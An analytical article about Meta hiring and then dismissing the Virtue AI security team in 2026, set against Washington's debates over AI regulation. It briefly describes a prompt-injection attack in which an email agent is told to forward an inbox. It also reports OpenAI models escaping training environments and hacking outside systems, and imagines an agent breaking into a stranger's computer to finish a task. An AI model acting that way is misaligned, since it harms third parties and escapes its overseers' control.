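# Meta's October 2026 dismissal of the Virtue AI team and what it shows about the company's AI safety posture

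## The hiring, the exit and how they were reported

In late June 2026, Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that sells companies tools to test and protect their AI systems. On 2 October, the news site Semafor reported that Meta was letting the group go. A Meta spokesperson attributed the exit to clashing work styles, according to Semafor, and very little else about it is public.

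Hiring and firing matter to outsiders because they are part of a company's safety posture, which is what it promises, staffs, publishes and does to limit harm from its AI. The exit might mean only that a working arrangement failed. It might also mean that Meta had not yet settled its approach to safety while politicians in Washington argued over rules, or that its commitment to safety was weakening. The reported facts fit all three explanations, and they come from so few reports that the exact wording of each matters more than usual.

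### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The Virtue AI staff joined Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds the company's most advanced AI models and products. Meta launched it in June 2025. According to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, Meta had until then spread its AI work over three main teams, including a products group and FAIR, its long-standing lab for fundamental AI research. Meta soon split the new division into four groups, its fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to the technology publication The Information. The company had been struggling to improve its newest models, and a large one called Behemoth was running late.

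In October 2025 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in a memo roughly 600 job cuts in MSL, which then had several thousand roles, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Wang cut jobs in FAIR and in the product and infrastructure units but spared the fourth and newest unit, TBD Lab, which was to have several leaders newly hired from Google, Apple and OpenAI. The people from Virtue AI therefore joined a one-year-old division that had already gone through a reorganisation and a round of layoffs.

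### What Virtue AI sells, and what kind of work it is

Virtue AI's customers are businesses. Its team develops tools for automated red teaming, runtime guardrails and AI governance, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, the first report of the hiring.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. In an automated version, software typically writes large numbers of hostile inputs, feeds them to the model under test and grades the replies. The developer can then use the inputs that got through to see where to retrain the model or add a check. A guardrail works while the system is running. It sits between the model and the people or software using it, examines requests, replies or actions, and blocks or changes the harmful ones. Governance tools keep track of which AI systems a company runs, which rules apply to each,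 and whether anyone has checked that they are followed.

Virtue AI aimed these tools particularly at AI agents, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a profile of Song in a Chinese technology outlet. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software instead of only answering questions, which gives attackers more targets. For example, an agent that manages someone's email might receive a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A red team tries this attack before the product ships, while a guardrail has to catch the forwarding command when the agent issues it.

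This example is a problem of AI security, which means protecting AI systems and the people using them from attackers. AI safety is the wider term for preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by pursuing the wrong goals. If the same email agent, with no attacker involved, deletes the inbox because its owner asked for fewer unread messages, that is a problem of alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable models could cause or enable, such as by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid.

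The categories overlap in practice. Red teamers can look for any of these failures, and a model that resists attackers is harder to misuse. But judging by its product list, Virtue AI's commercial work is closest to security. Journalists have labeled the company inconsistently. Axios called it an AI security startup in June, while Semafor's article on the exit calls it an "AI safety startup" in the first sentence and an "AI security startup" a few lines later. A reader who sees only "AI safety startup" could easily think Meta had disbanded a group working on alignment or catastrophic risk, but no published account of the team's duties at Meta supports that.

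### The June hiring

Axios reported on Thursday 25 June 2026 that Virtue AI co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo were joining MSL, citing an internal Meta post it had seen. Other members of the startup's team were also joining, but Axios did not say how many. Nobody disclosed the terms.

Meta recruited Virtue AI's founders and staff as a group without buying the whole company. Axios noted that Meta had done the same in March with Dreamer, a startup that helps people build agents. A startup that loses its people this way still exists as a company, though it may no longer have a business.

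The internal post's writer, whom Axios did not name, gave a product-related reason for hiring the team. Meta was shipping AI to billions of people and building more capable agents, and the writer called "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy" foundational to that. The passage Axios quoted mentions neither regulators nor frontier risk.

Journalists supplied the rest of the explanation that circulated in June. Axios placed the hiring in the context of problems at Anthropic, a rival AI developer that had released its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and then had to withdraw them. Writing for the trade site Social Media Today, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* that the US government had issued an export control directive barring Anthropic from supplying the models to foreign nationals. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about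 the models' use in cyberattacks. In Axios' view, AI companies were investing in agent security while waiting to see which models the White House might pull, and why. Hutchinson otherwise relied on Axios for the news, but added that the new staff might reassure businesses considering Meta's systems.

The Chinese profile, by 机器之心, went further, arguing that Meta would have to prove to regulators and the public that its models could withstand malicious use if it wanted to put AI in front of billions of people and continue its open-source strategy. That is a sensible account of Meta's incentives, but it did not come from Meta. The motive matters somewhat for understanding the exit, because a company that hires security experts to protect its agents still needs that protection four months later, whoever does the work, while one that hires them mainly to look responsible during a scare may lose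 interest when the scare passes. The published evidence about Meta's motives is a fragment of one internal post, which on its face supports the first explanation, that Meta's agents needed protecting.

The reporting lines are among the few organisational facts on record. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an MSL executive, while their co-founder Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, a fundamental research lab. Axios did not report whether the three continued to work as one team or where the rest of Virtue AI's staff were placed.

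### Dawn Song's title and aims

Most of the June coverage focused on Song, by far the best known of the three. In its profile's headline, 机器之心 called Song the leading figure in computer security, and the career the profile describes partly supports that. Song studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a master's degree in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 1999 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002, and later became a professor at Berkeley. Song's honours include a MacArthur Fellowship and membership of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. AMiner, a service that ranks researchers, lists Song as the world's most cited scholar in computer security.

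The profile singles out a 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis as a classic of the field. The method marks data that enters a program from an untrusted source, tracks it as the program runs, and raises an alarm if it reaches a point where it could control the program, for instance by determining which instruction the computer executes next. The email agent described above has a similar problem, since text from a stranger ends up determining what the software does. A company building agents would have good reason to want someone with this background.

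Song's title at Meta was vice president of AI research. The headline of Hale (2026), *The goal is not to replace humans*, published by TechRadar on 29 June, called Song "AI research chief". This overstates the role, since Fergus ran Meta's fundamental research lab and Song reported to Friedman. Song's actual title is still notable because it mentions neither safety nor security.

Song did not stress them either in the remarks that Hale reported. Song saw "economically valuable" AI agents as the next frontier. Song also said that AI should add to what people can do, not replace them, and that many of the benchmarks researchers use to rank models had little relevance for companies struggling to show a return on their spending. These views were consistent with Song's recent academic work. About two weeks before the move, 机器之心 had covered Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from Song's Berkeley group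 that measures whether agents can complete economically valuable work across a broad range of real occupations. The group had tested Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other leading systems on it.

The remarks make it harder to describe the group simply as a safety team that Meta hired and then dismissed. At least one of its senior members arrived with a general research title and a public interest in making agents useful, and the internal post had also mentioned safety and product reliability together. The remarks don't show that Song had lost interest in security, though, and a few comments in the week of a job announcement are a poor guide to what someone does at work.

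### The October exit

*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) broke the news for Semafor on the afternoon of Friday 2 October. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone had told Semafor that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Three weeks earlier, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that another MSL researcher was leaving, though nobody has connected the two departures.

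Stone was quoted as saying, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." The sentence expresses disappointment but doesn't specify who was disappointed, what the plan had been, or why it didn't work out.

The cause comes from a different sentence, in which Gold wrote that Stone was "chalking it up to clashing work styles". Gold was paraphrasing Stone, not quoting him. There is no reason to think that Gold got the gist wrong, but Stone may have used a different phrase about ways of working or given a longer explanation. Any argument that depends on the word "styles" therefore relies on Gold's wording. The phrase could also describe many kinds of quarrel, such as one over pace, who makes decisions, or how much researchers may publish.

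Stone also said, again in Gold's paraphrase, that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. This list is broader than anything Axios quoted from the internal post in June, and it goes well beyond the security tools Virtue AI was known for. It could hint that the departing staff were never central to Meta's safety work, but it could as easily be a spokesperson's standard reply to a reporter asking why the safety people had gone. In Gold's account, Stone gave no names, numbers or projects, so the assurance contains nothing an outsider could check.

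Gold added that the departures show a company still shaping its strategy on AI safety, a judgement Stone did not make. The article also mentions Virtue AI's earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. This work with two of Meta's main rivals and a government agency makes it harder to explain the exit by a lack of competence.

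Stone, Meta's spokesperson, confirmed that the company let these people go, and this is almost certainly true because a company gains nothing by inventing a failed hire. The stated cause, a clash of styles, is less certain. Such a clash is nobody's fault and invites no further questions, so Meta would have had reason to offer that explanation whether or not it was the main one.

### How the story changed in the retelling

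Jeon (전, 2026) reported the news to Korean readers on 3 October in the online outlet iNews24, under the headline *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (roughly, "Meta fires AI safety experts three months after hiring them... 'AI safety research continues'"). The article credits Semafor for the news and repeats most of what Gold had written, but several details differ.

| | Gold, Semafor, 2 October | 전, iNews24, 3 October |
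|---|---|---|
| What happened | Headline: Meta "parts ways". Text: Meta is "letting go of employees" | Headline and text: Meta has fired them (*haego*) |
| Time at Meta | Four months | Headline: three months. Text: a little over three |
| Stone's sentence | "The arrangement" did not work out as planned | "This *hyeobui*", a word nearer to "consultation", did not go as planned |
| What MSL still works on | AI safety, alignment and frontier risk | AI safety, alignment, "risk management" and so on |
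| Type of company | AI safety startup, later AI security startup | AI safety startup |

The change most readers would notice is the verb. "Parts ways" suggests that both sides agreed to separate, while "fires" presents the exit as Meta's decision. Gold's own text, which has Meta letting employees go, is closer to the Korean headline than to the English one above it, so 전 did not so much exaggerate the story as drop the diplomatic phrasing. The tense also changed slightly, from Gold's description of something under way to a Korean version in which it had already happened.

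The translation of Stone's assurance lost more. "Frontier risk," a technical term for severe harm from the most capable models, became "risk management," which could describe the work of any compliance department. The headline also puts the continuation of "AI safety research" in quotation marks, as if quoting someone at Meta, but Gold had paraphrased Stone and mentioned a focus on safety, not research. Axios had found Meta's reasons for the June hiring in an internal post, but the Korean text presents them as an explanation Meta gave at the time. It also renders the post's "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as stability and reliability.

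The article adds the names of the three founders, an explanation of alignment for general readers, and Mark Zuckerberg's view that AI developers, rather than outside regulators, should set their pace of development. It also carries a photograph of Zuckerberg with President Trump after a White House lunch for AI executives on 29 September. The lunch and the exit were three days apart, and a reader could infer a connection, but the article reports none.

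The Korean report adds no facts about the exit to those in Gold's article, so the two amount to one source, which relies on a single named person, a Meta spokesperson. The hiring is better documented. Axios had seen the internal post, and 机器之心 reported that Song had announced the move the same Thursday. There are therefore accounts of the hiring from both Meta and one of the people it hired, while only Meta has described the exit.

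The three-month and four-month figures differ mostly because people count months differently. Axios' report on 25 June and Gold's on 2 October are 99 days apart, or three months and one week. 전 counted elapsed time, while Gold's "four months after they joined the company in June" works if one counts calendar months from June to October. For a full four months to have passed, the staff would have had to start by 2 June, more than three weeks before Axios wrote that Meta "is hiring" them. That is possible, but nothing on record suggests it. Both figures measure the gap between announcements, and nobody has published the dates on which the staff started or stopped work.

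### What is not public

The most basic gap in the reporting is how many people left. Axios did not report how many Virtue AI employees Meta had hired, so the size of the original group is also unknown. Gold's sentence about the employees Meta hired from the startup reads most naturally as all of them, including the founders, but it names no one. The Korean article names Li, Song and Koyejo only as people Meta recruited in June. Koyejo's case is the least clear of the three, because Koyejo had a position in FAIR and a separate boss, and could have stayed without contradicting anything Stone is quoted as saying.

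It is also unclear whether Meta or the team first wanted to end the arrangement. Meta says it let the staff go, which justifies calling this a dismissal. But people who have fallen out with an employer sometimes ask to leave first, or make it clear that they will, and the paperwork can look the same. The phrase "didn't work out as planned" would fit either case. It would also fit a disagreement over safety, for instance if the team had wanted more testing before a release than Meta would accept. No evidence has appeared for or against such a dispute.

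The financial terms have been secret since June. Stone's word "arrangement" may refer only to employment contracts, or it may include an agreement with Virtue AI as a company, such as a licence to its software. If Meta acquired rights to the red-teaming and guardrail tools, it could keep using them without the people who built them, and the exit would have harmed its security work less than it seems from the headlines. Otherwise, the tools presumably left with the team.

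Little is publicly known about what the team did in its three months at Meta. No Meta product, paper or test result is known to credit the Virtue AI group, but that means very little after so short a time. Outsiders also don't know what stopped when the group left or who took over its work.

The founders could settle much of this, but none of them is known to have spoken publicly about leaving. Their silence is hard to interpret because departing executives often sign agreements that limit what they may say, and academics with a lab to fund have their own reasons not to quarrel with a large technology company. Where they went next is also uncertain. 전 described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of the university's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. 机器之心 had listed the same two posts in its June article about Song joining Meta, so Song seems to have held them throughout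 rather than returned to them after leaving. No comparable information is available for Li and Koyejo.

The last open question is what happened to Virtue AI. Axios wrote that "three founders" and "members" of the wider team were leaving for Meta, so others may have stayed, possibly including another founder. But 机器之心 called Li and Koyejo "the other two founders", which suggests there were only three. No one involved has said whether anyone kept the business running over the summer, whether its customers stayed, or whether the people Meta let go have a company to return to.

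## The first reading: a working arrangement that failed

Meta's explanation for the exit is also the most ordinary one: the company recruited a team, the two sides didn't work well together, and Meta ended the arrangement after about three months. This explanation should be taken seriously because startup teams often settle badly into large companies, and this one arrived at Meta in a year of mass layoffs and transfers.

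### How a team hire works, and why it can fail quickly

A company that buys a startup outright gets everything the startup has, including its contracts, code and debts. In a team hire, it gets only the people and, often, a licence to use the startup's technology. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Meta's with Scale AI, the startup Wang ran before becoming Meta's chief AI officer. The employer gets people who already know how to work together, and it negotiates once instead of separately with each person. Two former US competition officials have suggested that such deals also appeal to employers because they may escape the scrutiny regulators give to company purchases.

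Meta's hiring of the team behind Dreamer, an agent-building startup, in March 2026 gives an idea of the terms it may have offered Virtue AI, though it is not known whether they were similar. Dreamer had raised $56 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its founders and staff went to MSL to work on agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026), while Dreamer remained a separate legal entity and gave Meta a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Its backers were to receive more than they had invested. Wang had invested in Dreamer in 2024. The founders had also demonstrated the product to Zuckerberg and Friedman, according to The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions*.

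The weak point of any such deal is that people, unlike patents, can leave. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* reports on a study by Daniel Kim, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, who used US census data to examine some 4,000 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011. About 350,000 workers moved to new employers through these purchases, and 33% of them left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience.

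Kim attributes this to a mismatch between people and organisations. People who join startups usually like risk and autonomy, while a large company has layers of approval and a formal culture. Ordinary recruits have chosen the company and gone through its interviews, but most of a startup's staff have no say in who buys it. Caminade and colleagues review research suggesting that senior people are especially likely to leave, and cite a study in which poor integration drove key recruits out early.

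Kim's later paper, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found that the difference in turnover was smaller for people who had spent longer at the startup, for teams whose founders stayed together, and for startups that the buyer kept as a separate unit. Virtue AI was only about two years old, so few of its people can have been there long. Three of its founders came to Meta, but they reported to two different bosses. Kim studied purchases of whole companies, so the findings may not apply exactly to a team hire, though it is hard to see why turnover would be lower after one.

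The two bosses ran different groups. Under the structure Meta adopted in August 2025, FAIR kept to long-term projects and basic science, while Friedman's group put models and research into consumer products, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. If that division still held in June 2026, Li and Song had product deadlines and Koyejo mostly did not. Suppose Koyejo found a new way to trick an agent into leaking data. At Virtue AI, the founders could have agreed on a fix and built it into their own product, but at Meta the fix would have needed time from a group with another manager and its own launch schedule. Nobody has reported such a case, but a phrase like "clashing work styles" would describe that sort of everyday friction well.

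### What the team expected from Meta

Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?") is the fullest account of the team's hopes. The Chinese technology site published the feature on 14 July, less than three weeks after news of the hiring. It is a friendly article, told largely from Bo Li's side, and nobody involved yet had a reason to describe problems, but it still records what the team thought it had agreed to.

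Meta was already a Virtue AI customer, according to Leiphone. It had its own model, product and security teams and was not easy to persuade, but after using the startup's technology for a while, it became interested in the people who had built it. Li's team was drawn to Meta's plan for personalised agents, which would learn a user's preferences and carry out tasks for them. The team saw a chance to put two years of work into products with billions of users.

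Before accepting, the team also had doubts about how much research autonomy it would keep, whether it would stay together, and what would happen to its products and existing customers. Its main question was whether it could influence Meta's core systems or would have only a marginal role. Other companies, which Leiphone did not name, had also shown interest in acquiring Virtue AI. The team chose Meta because the company's product direction, its security needs and the position it offered seemed the best match.

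This supports Meta's explanation in one respect. The team cared about staying together and having influence, and knew other companies wanted it. People in that position have little reason to put up with a disappointing job, and an employer that senses this has less reason to keep trying. Song also seems to have kept a professorship at Berkeley throughout. But almost any founders considering such a deal would have the same doubts, so the list is weak evidence that any of them came true.

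The earlier customer relationship is harder to reconcile with this reading. The mismatch Kim describes arises largely because the two sides have not vetted each other, but Meta had used the product and the team had dealt with Meta's engineers, so they had done so at least partly. Still, a supplier can list weaknesses and leave the customer to decide what to fix, whereas an employee has to get the fixes made, often by colleagues with other priorities. Meta could have been very happy with Virtue AI as a supplier and still found its founders difficult as colleagues, or the reverse.

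Li's view of safety work would have made this more likely. According to Leiphone, Li thought it inadequate for agents to treat safety as a last check before release, as companies often do. Li wanted it built into product design, permissions and the choice of an agent's tools, with red teamers working alongside developers from training onwards. Virtue AI's software for agents followed the same idea, since it could also restrict which systems an agent could access. A team that works this way needs a say in other people's projects from the start, which is a lot for newcomers to ask.

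### A company in upheaval

Meta had lost recruits quickly before. Digital Watch's *Meta faces turmoil as AI hiring spree backfires* reports that in MSL's first months in 2025, some of the researchers it had hired from rivals left within weeks, citing cultural clashes and frustration with how Meta worked. Meta had given the newcomers a lot of autonomy, which caused tension with its existing teams. The article is a short second-hand summary that names none of the people who left, but their reasons are very similar to the one Stone gave a year later. In those cases the complaint came from the recruits, which makes it more believable that outsiders found it difficult to work at MSL.

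Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left at the end of 2025 to found a startup after Meta had placed him under Wang. He told the *Financial Times* that Wang had no research experience and was pursuing a dead end, according to AFP's *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). LeCun openly disagreed about the direction of research as well as about management.

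Layoffs are different, because they remove positions regardless of what the company thinks of the people in them. But they also affect everyone who stays or joins later. Meta had concluded that its older AI groups were too bureaucratic. When it cut roughly 600 AI jobs in October 2025, Wang wrote in a memo seen by Axios that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". A preference for fewer conversations matters for a safety team, because much of its work adds conversations before a decision.

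Far larger cuts followed in spring 2026. In January, Zuckerberg and other senior executives had drawn up Project OT, a plan to hand much of the staff's daily work to AI agents, and had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. On 20 May Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and in the same week moved another 7,000 people into AI roles. The night before the cuts, Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round due in November. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Reuters drew this account from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, and that Meta confirmed the project existed.

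Many of those who stayed were angry. In *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, Stan (2026) described a unit of 6,500 people in open revolt, where engineers had been drafted to label data and Meta's chief technology officer had called the reorganisation "atrocious". More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, according to The Straits Times. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data had become visible to all staff. Axios reported the Virtue AI hiring three days later.

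The software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz dated the change in Meta's engineering culture to around April. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) argued that engineers had until then been free to do good work and to balance business interests against sound engineering. He wrote as an angry critic of Meta's leadership, but if he is right about the date, and the Virtue AI team formed its opinion of Meta mainly as a supplier before April, the company it joined in June may have been quite different from the one it thought it knew. Nobody has reported how far the unrest reached into the groups where the team's members worked.

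In April 2026, Meta put Emily Dalton Smith in charge of improving the AI tools its own employees use. About two months later she was leaving, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*. She had been at Meta since 2015 and agreed to help with the handover. Meta gave no reason for the move. Andrew Tulloch, a well-paid researcher who had come from the startup Thinking Machines, left MSL in September after about eleven months. He had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models, according to a person who spoke to Albergotti. That suggests he planned his resignation, but his reason is also unclear.

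Other AI companies also lose people quickly. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, who joined MSL in August 2026, had gone from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI earlier that year, and that he was the latest leading researcher to move between several rivals. A short stay at Meta is therefore weaker evidence of a problem there than it would be in an industry with less turnover. We also cannot calculate a turnover rate from these cases, because there are no public figures for how many people MSL has hired and lost, and journalists write about researchers who quit after a month far more often than about those who stay.

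### Testing the explanation

The general case for Meta's explanation is strong, but it fits the Virtue AI exit less well. The layoffs removed positions, while LeCun and Tulloch apparently left by choice. None of these cases involved Meta recruiting a whole team and letting it go a few months later. Kim's account of mismatch is also mainly about people who decide to leave, whereas Meta says it made the decision here.

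The timing is also unusual. If the departures in Kim's data had been spread evenly over the first year, about 9% of the acquired workers would have left by day 99, the day of Gold's report. Real departures are surely less even, but ordinary turnover would still be spread over many months. People who leave together probably have a shared reason, such as a quarrel, a decision from above, or a wish to stay together.

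A quarrel with one manager would not easily explain the departure of all three founders Meta had hired, because they did not all report to the same person. If Koyejo left FAIR when Li and Song left, then either both working arrangements failed within the same three months, or the founders had chosen to stay or leave together, or someone above Friedman and Fergus made the decision. If Koyejo stayed, a quarrel with one manager becomes more plausible, since the trouble could have been confined to Friedman's side. Gold's wording suggests that everyone left, but doesn't settle it.

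Meta also had other options. After cutting 8,000 jobs, it still had roughly 70,000 employees, and it had expected most of the people affected by the October 2025 cuts to find other work inside the company. It could in principle have moved the Virtue AI staff to a different manager, reunited them in one group, or kept them on as outside suppliers. Perhaps it offered all of this and they refused. But companies usually try to solve a mere difference in habits with a transfer, so ending the arrangement so soon suggests that the disagreement was deeper, or that one side had lost interest.

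The most serious difficulty is that "clashing work styles" could also describe a dispute about safety. Suppose the team wanted an agent to ask for confirmation before every payment, and the product group thought users would hate the interruptions. The team would consider the product group reckless, and the product group would find the team slow and rigid. After a few such arguments, both might honestly say that they had different styles of working, when they actually disagreed about how much risk to accept. Li wanted to involve safety staff from the start of development, which would have made such arguments more frequent, especially in a division whose leader wanted fewer conversations before each decision. There is no evidence that this happened, but Meta has not named any other disagreement either.

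A spokesperson's statement can be accurate and still leave out the important part. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Shengjia Zhao, a senior MSL researcher, had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork before Meta made Zhao chief scientist. Stone answered that Zhao had co-founded MSL and held a leadership role from the beginning. The Decoder pointed out that this did not contradict the report that Zhao had nearly left.

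The two sides very probably did clash, because almost any reason for the exit would have led to a clash by the end. Meta's explanation is therefore easy to believe, but it reveals little about the cause. The evidence about team hires and Meta's troubled year makes an ordinary failure quite likely, and that would be enough to explain why a startup team was gone by October. The evidence doesn't make a fight over safety unlikely, though, since people at a company in a hurry can be expected to argue about how much testing is enough.

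## The second reading: Meta's safety strategy is still unsettled while Washington debates rules

Washington's main argument about AI that summer was also about how much testing is enough. In Semafor's article on the Virtue AI team's exit, Gold linked the two, writing that the departures showed Meta "still shaping its strategy around AI and AI safety" amid new calls for regulation. On this reading, the trouble came less from anyone's habits than from Meta hiring a safety and security team before it had decided what it wanted from one, and later wanting something different.

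Gold cited no document, policy change or person at Meta to show that the strategy was unsettled, and the word "amid" expresses timing, not cause. Gold's attention to Washington is easy to understand, though, because two days earlier *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) had traced a new White House agreement on AI to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive.

The day after the exit story, 전 reported to Korean readers that Meta's decision came while people inside and outside the industry were arguing over safety rules and the pace of development. It drew no conclusion about Meta's strategy and offered no evidence linking the decision to that debate. Support for this reading therefore has to come from what is known about the pressure on Meta in Washington and the company's response.

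### The rules on offer

Even before the hiring, the government wanted to see powerful models early. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that asked for a month's access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 3 and 4 August, White House officials went through the resulting testing scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies could submit a model up to 30 days before release but did not have to, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a personal blog post by Goryachev (2026).

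By then officials were also considering something stricter. In July Demis Hassabis, the Nobel-winning Google DeepMind scientist, had proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerages. The brokerages fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews its rule changes. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* (roughly, "Meta's Zuckerberg privately phoned Trump"), by 张雅琦 (2026) for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, gives the fullest account of what followed. In mid-August, White House officials described their own version of the plan to Trump and, separately, to Meta and other companies. The new body would test AI models for risks before anyone deployed them.

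David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, preferred to copy the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which runs a voluntary rating scheme for films. He argued on a podcast on 21 August that the association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting its own standards. He compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for inspection. Meta would presumably have had to submit each new model and wait for the result under the FINRA plan, but could have launched without a rating under the MPA plan.

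Still, industry would have run both of the proposed regulators. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) concluded that the White House was debating how much self-regulation to have, not whether to have it. Constantin also saw a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after companies spoke to officials.

### Meta's lobbying

Zuckerberg and Trump discussed the proposed regulator by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official recalled that Zuckerberg clearly opposed it. Another person familiar with the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course, but told him he should appoint people who shared his own view of AI. Most observers consider that view permissive. Both accounts suggest that Zuckerberg wanted either no regulator or a lenient one.

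The coverage also differs on who phoned whom. According to the headlines of Constantin's and 张雅琦's articles, Zuckerberg phoned Trump, but the second person said that Trump placed the call, and The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports the same. The difference matters a little, because Zuckerberg would have been lobbying harder if he had called Trump to stop a regulator than if he had answered Trump's question. All of these articles rely on reporting by Politico and Business Insider, which relied on unnamed people. Meta declined to comment, and the White House was still considering the plan in early September.

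Zuckerberg had argued along similar lines in public. His August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to leaving the most capable AI in the hands of a few institutions. According to 张雅琦, the essay also favoured close cooperation between government and AI companies, but described any policy that delayed a model's release, even by a month, as a major risk to America's lead over China. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) links this warning to the phone call in its headline, whereas 张雅琦 attributes it to the essay. The access period in the June order was also a month, so the argument left very little room for any compulsory testing.

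### Leaving the pace to each company

The debate intensified in September. Over the summer, OpenAI models had escaped their training environments and hacked outside systems. Then Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and support for regulation grew (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed it, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026).

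Zuckerberg declined to join them. In a post on X on 15 September, he wrote that each AI company should decide for itself how fast it can safely go, and has both the means and the motive to do so (Zuckerberg, 2026). He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, and any lab that neglects it will fall behind. Companies also face heavy liability if their models cause harm.

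The commercial argument works best when customers are the ones harmed. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong files can switch to another company. But if the agent breaks into a stranger's computer because that was the quickest way to finish its owner's task, the owner may never find out, or may even be pleased with the result. Liability is supposed to protect the stranger, but it applies only after the damage, and only if someone can trace the break-in to the model.

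People who want a coordinated slowdown usually worry that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals. If Zuckerberg is right about customers, careful companies will win business and won't need an agreement to protect them. His argument depends largely on whether customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one before something goes wrong. The summer's hacks don't settle this, but they show that OpenAI's commercial incentives weren't enough to prevent them.

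Zuckerberg cited Muse, the AI agent Meta had launched earlier that month, as an example of self-restraint. Meta had held it back for several months, by its own account to work on safety and security, and had not asked competitors to do the same. That delay is hard to reconcile with the August warning about a delay of a single month. A delay may do less harm when a company chooses it for one product than when a government imposes it on every American developer, but the post did not make that argument.

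The post discusses the proposed slowdown and mentions neither regulators nor new laws. 전's summary, that Zuckerberg wanted developers rather than outside regulation to set the pace, was fair, but it combined the post with objections he had made elsewhere. His position had not changed by 26 September, when Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) again reported him saying that companies could pause on their own over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make AI safe.

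### The White House accord

Three days later, on 29 September, Zuckerberg had lunch at the White House with Trump and other technology executives, and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch but did not sign.

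The accord's signatories promise "four layers of controls and auditing", which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. For example, a developer's staff might test a model and restrict what it can do, an internal auditor might check that they had done so, an outside firm might check again, and directors would be responsible for the whole process. The accord is one page long and leaves most of these details to the companies.

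Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It contains no penalties and had no timetable when the companies signed it. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Meta could therefore have ignored the accord in October without breaking any law, though doing so would have strengthened the case for Congress to pass one.

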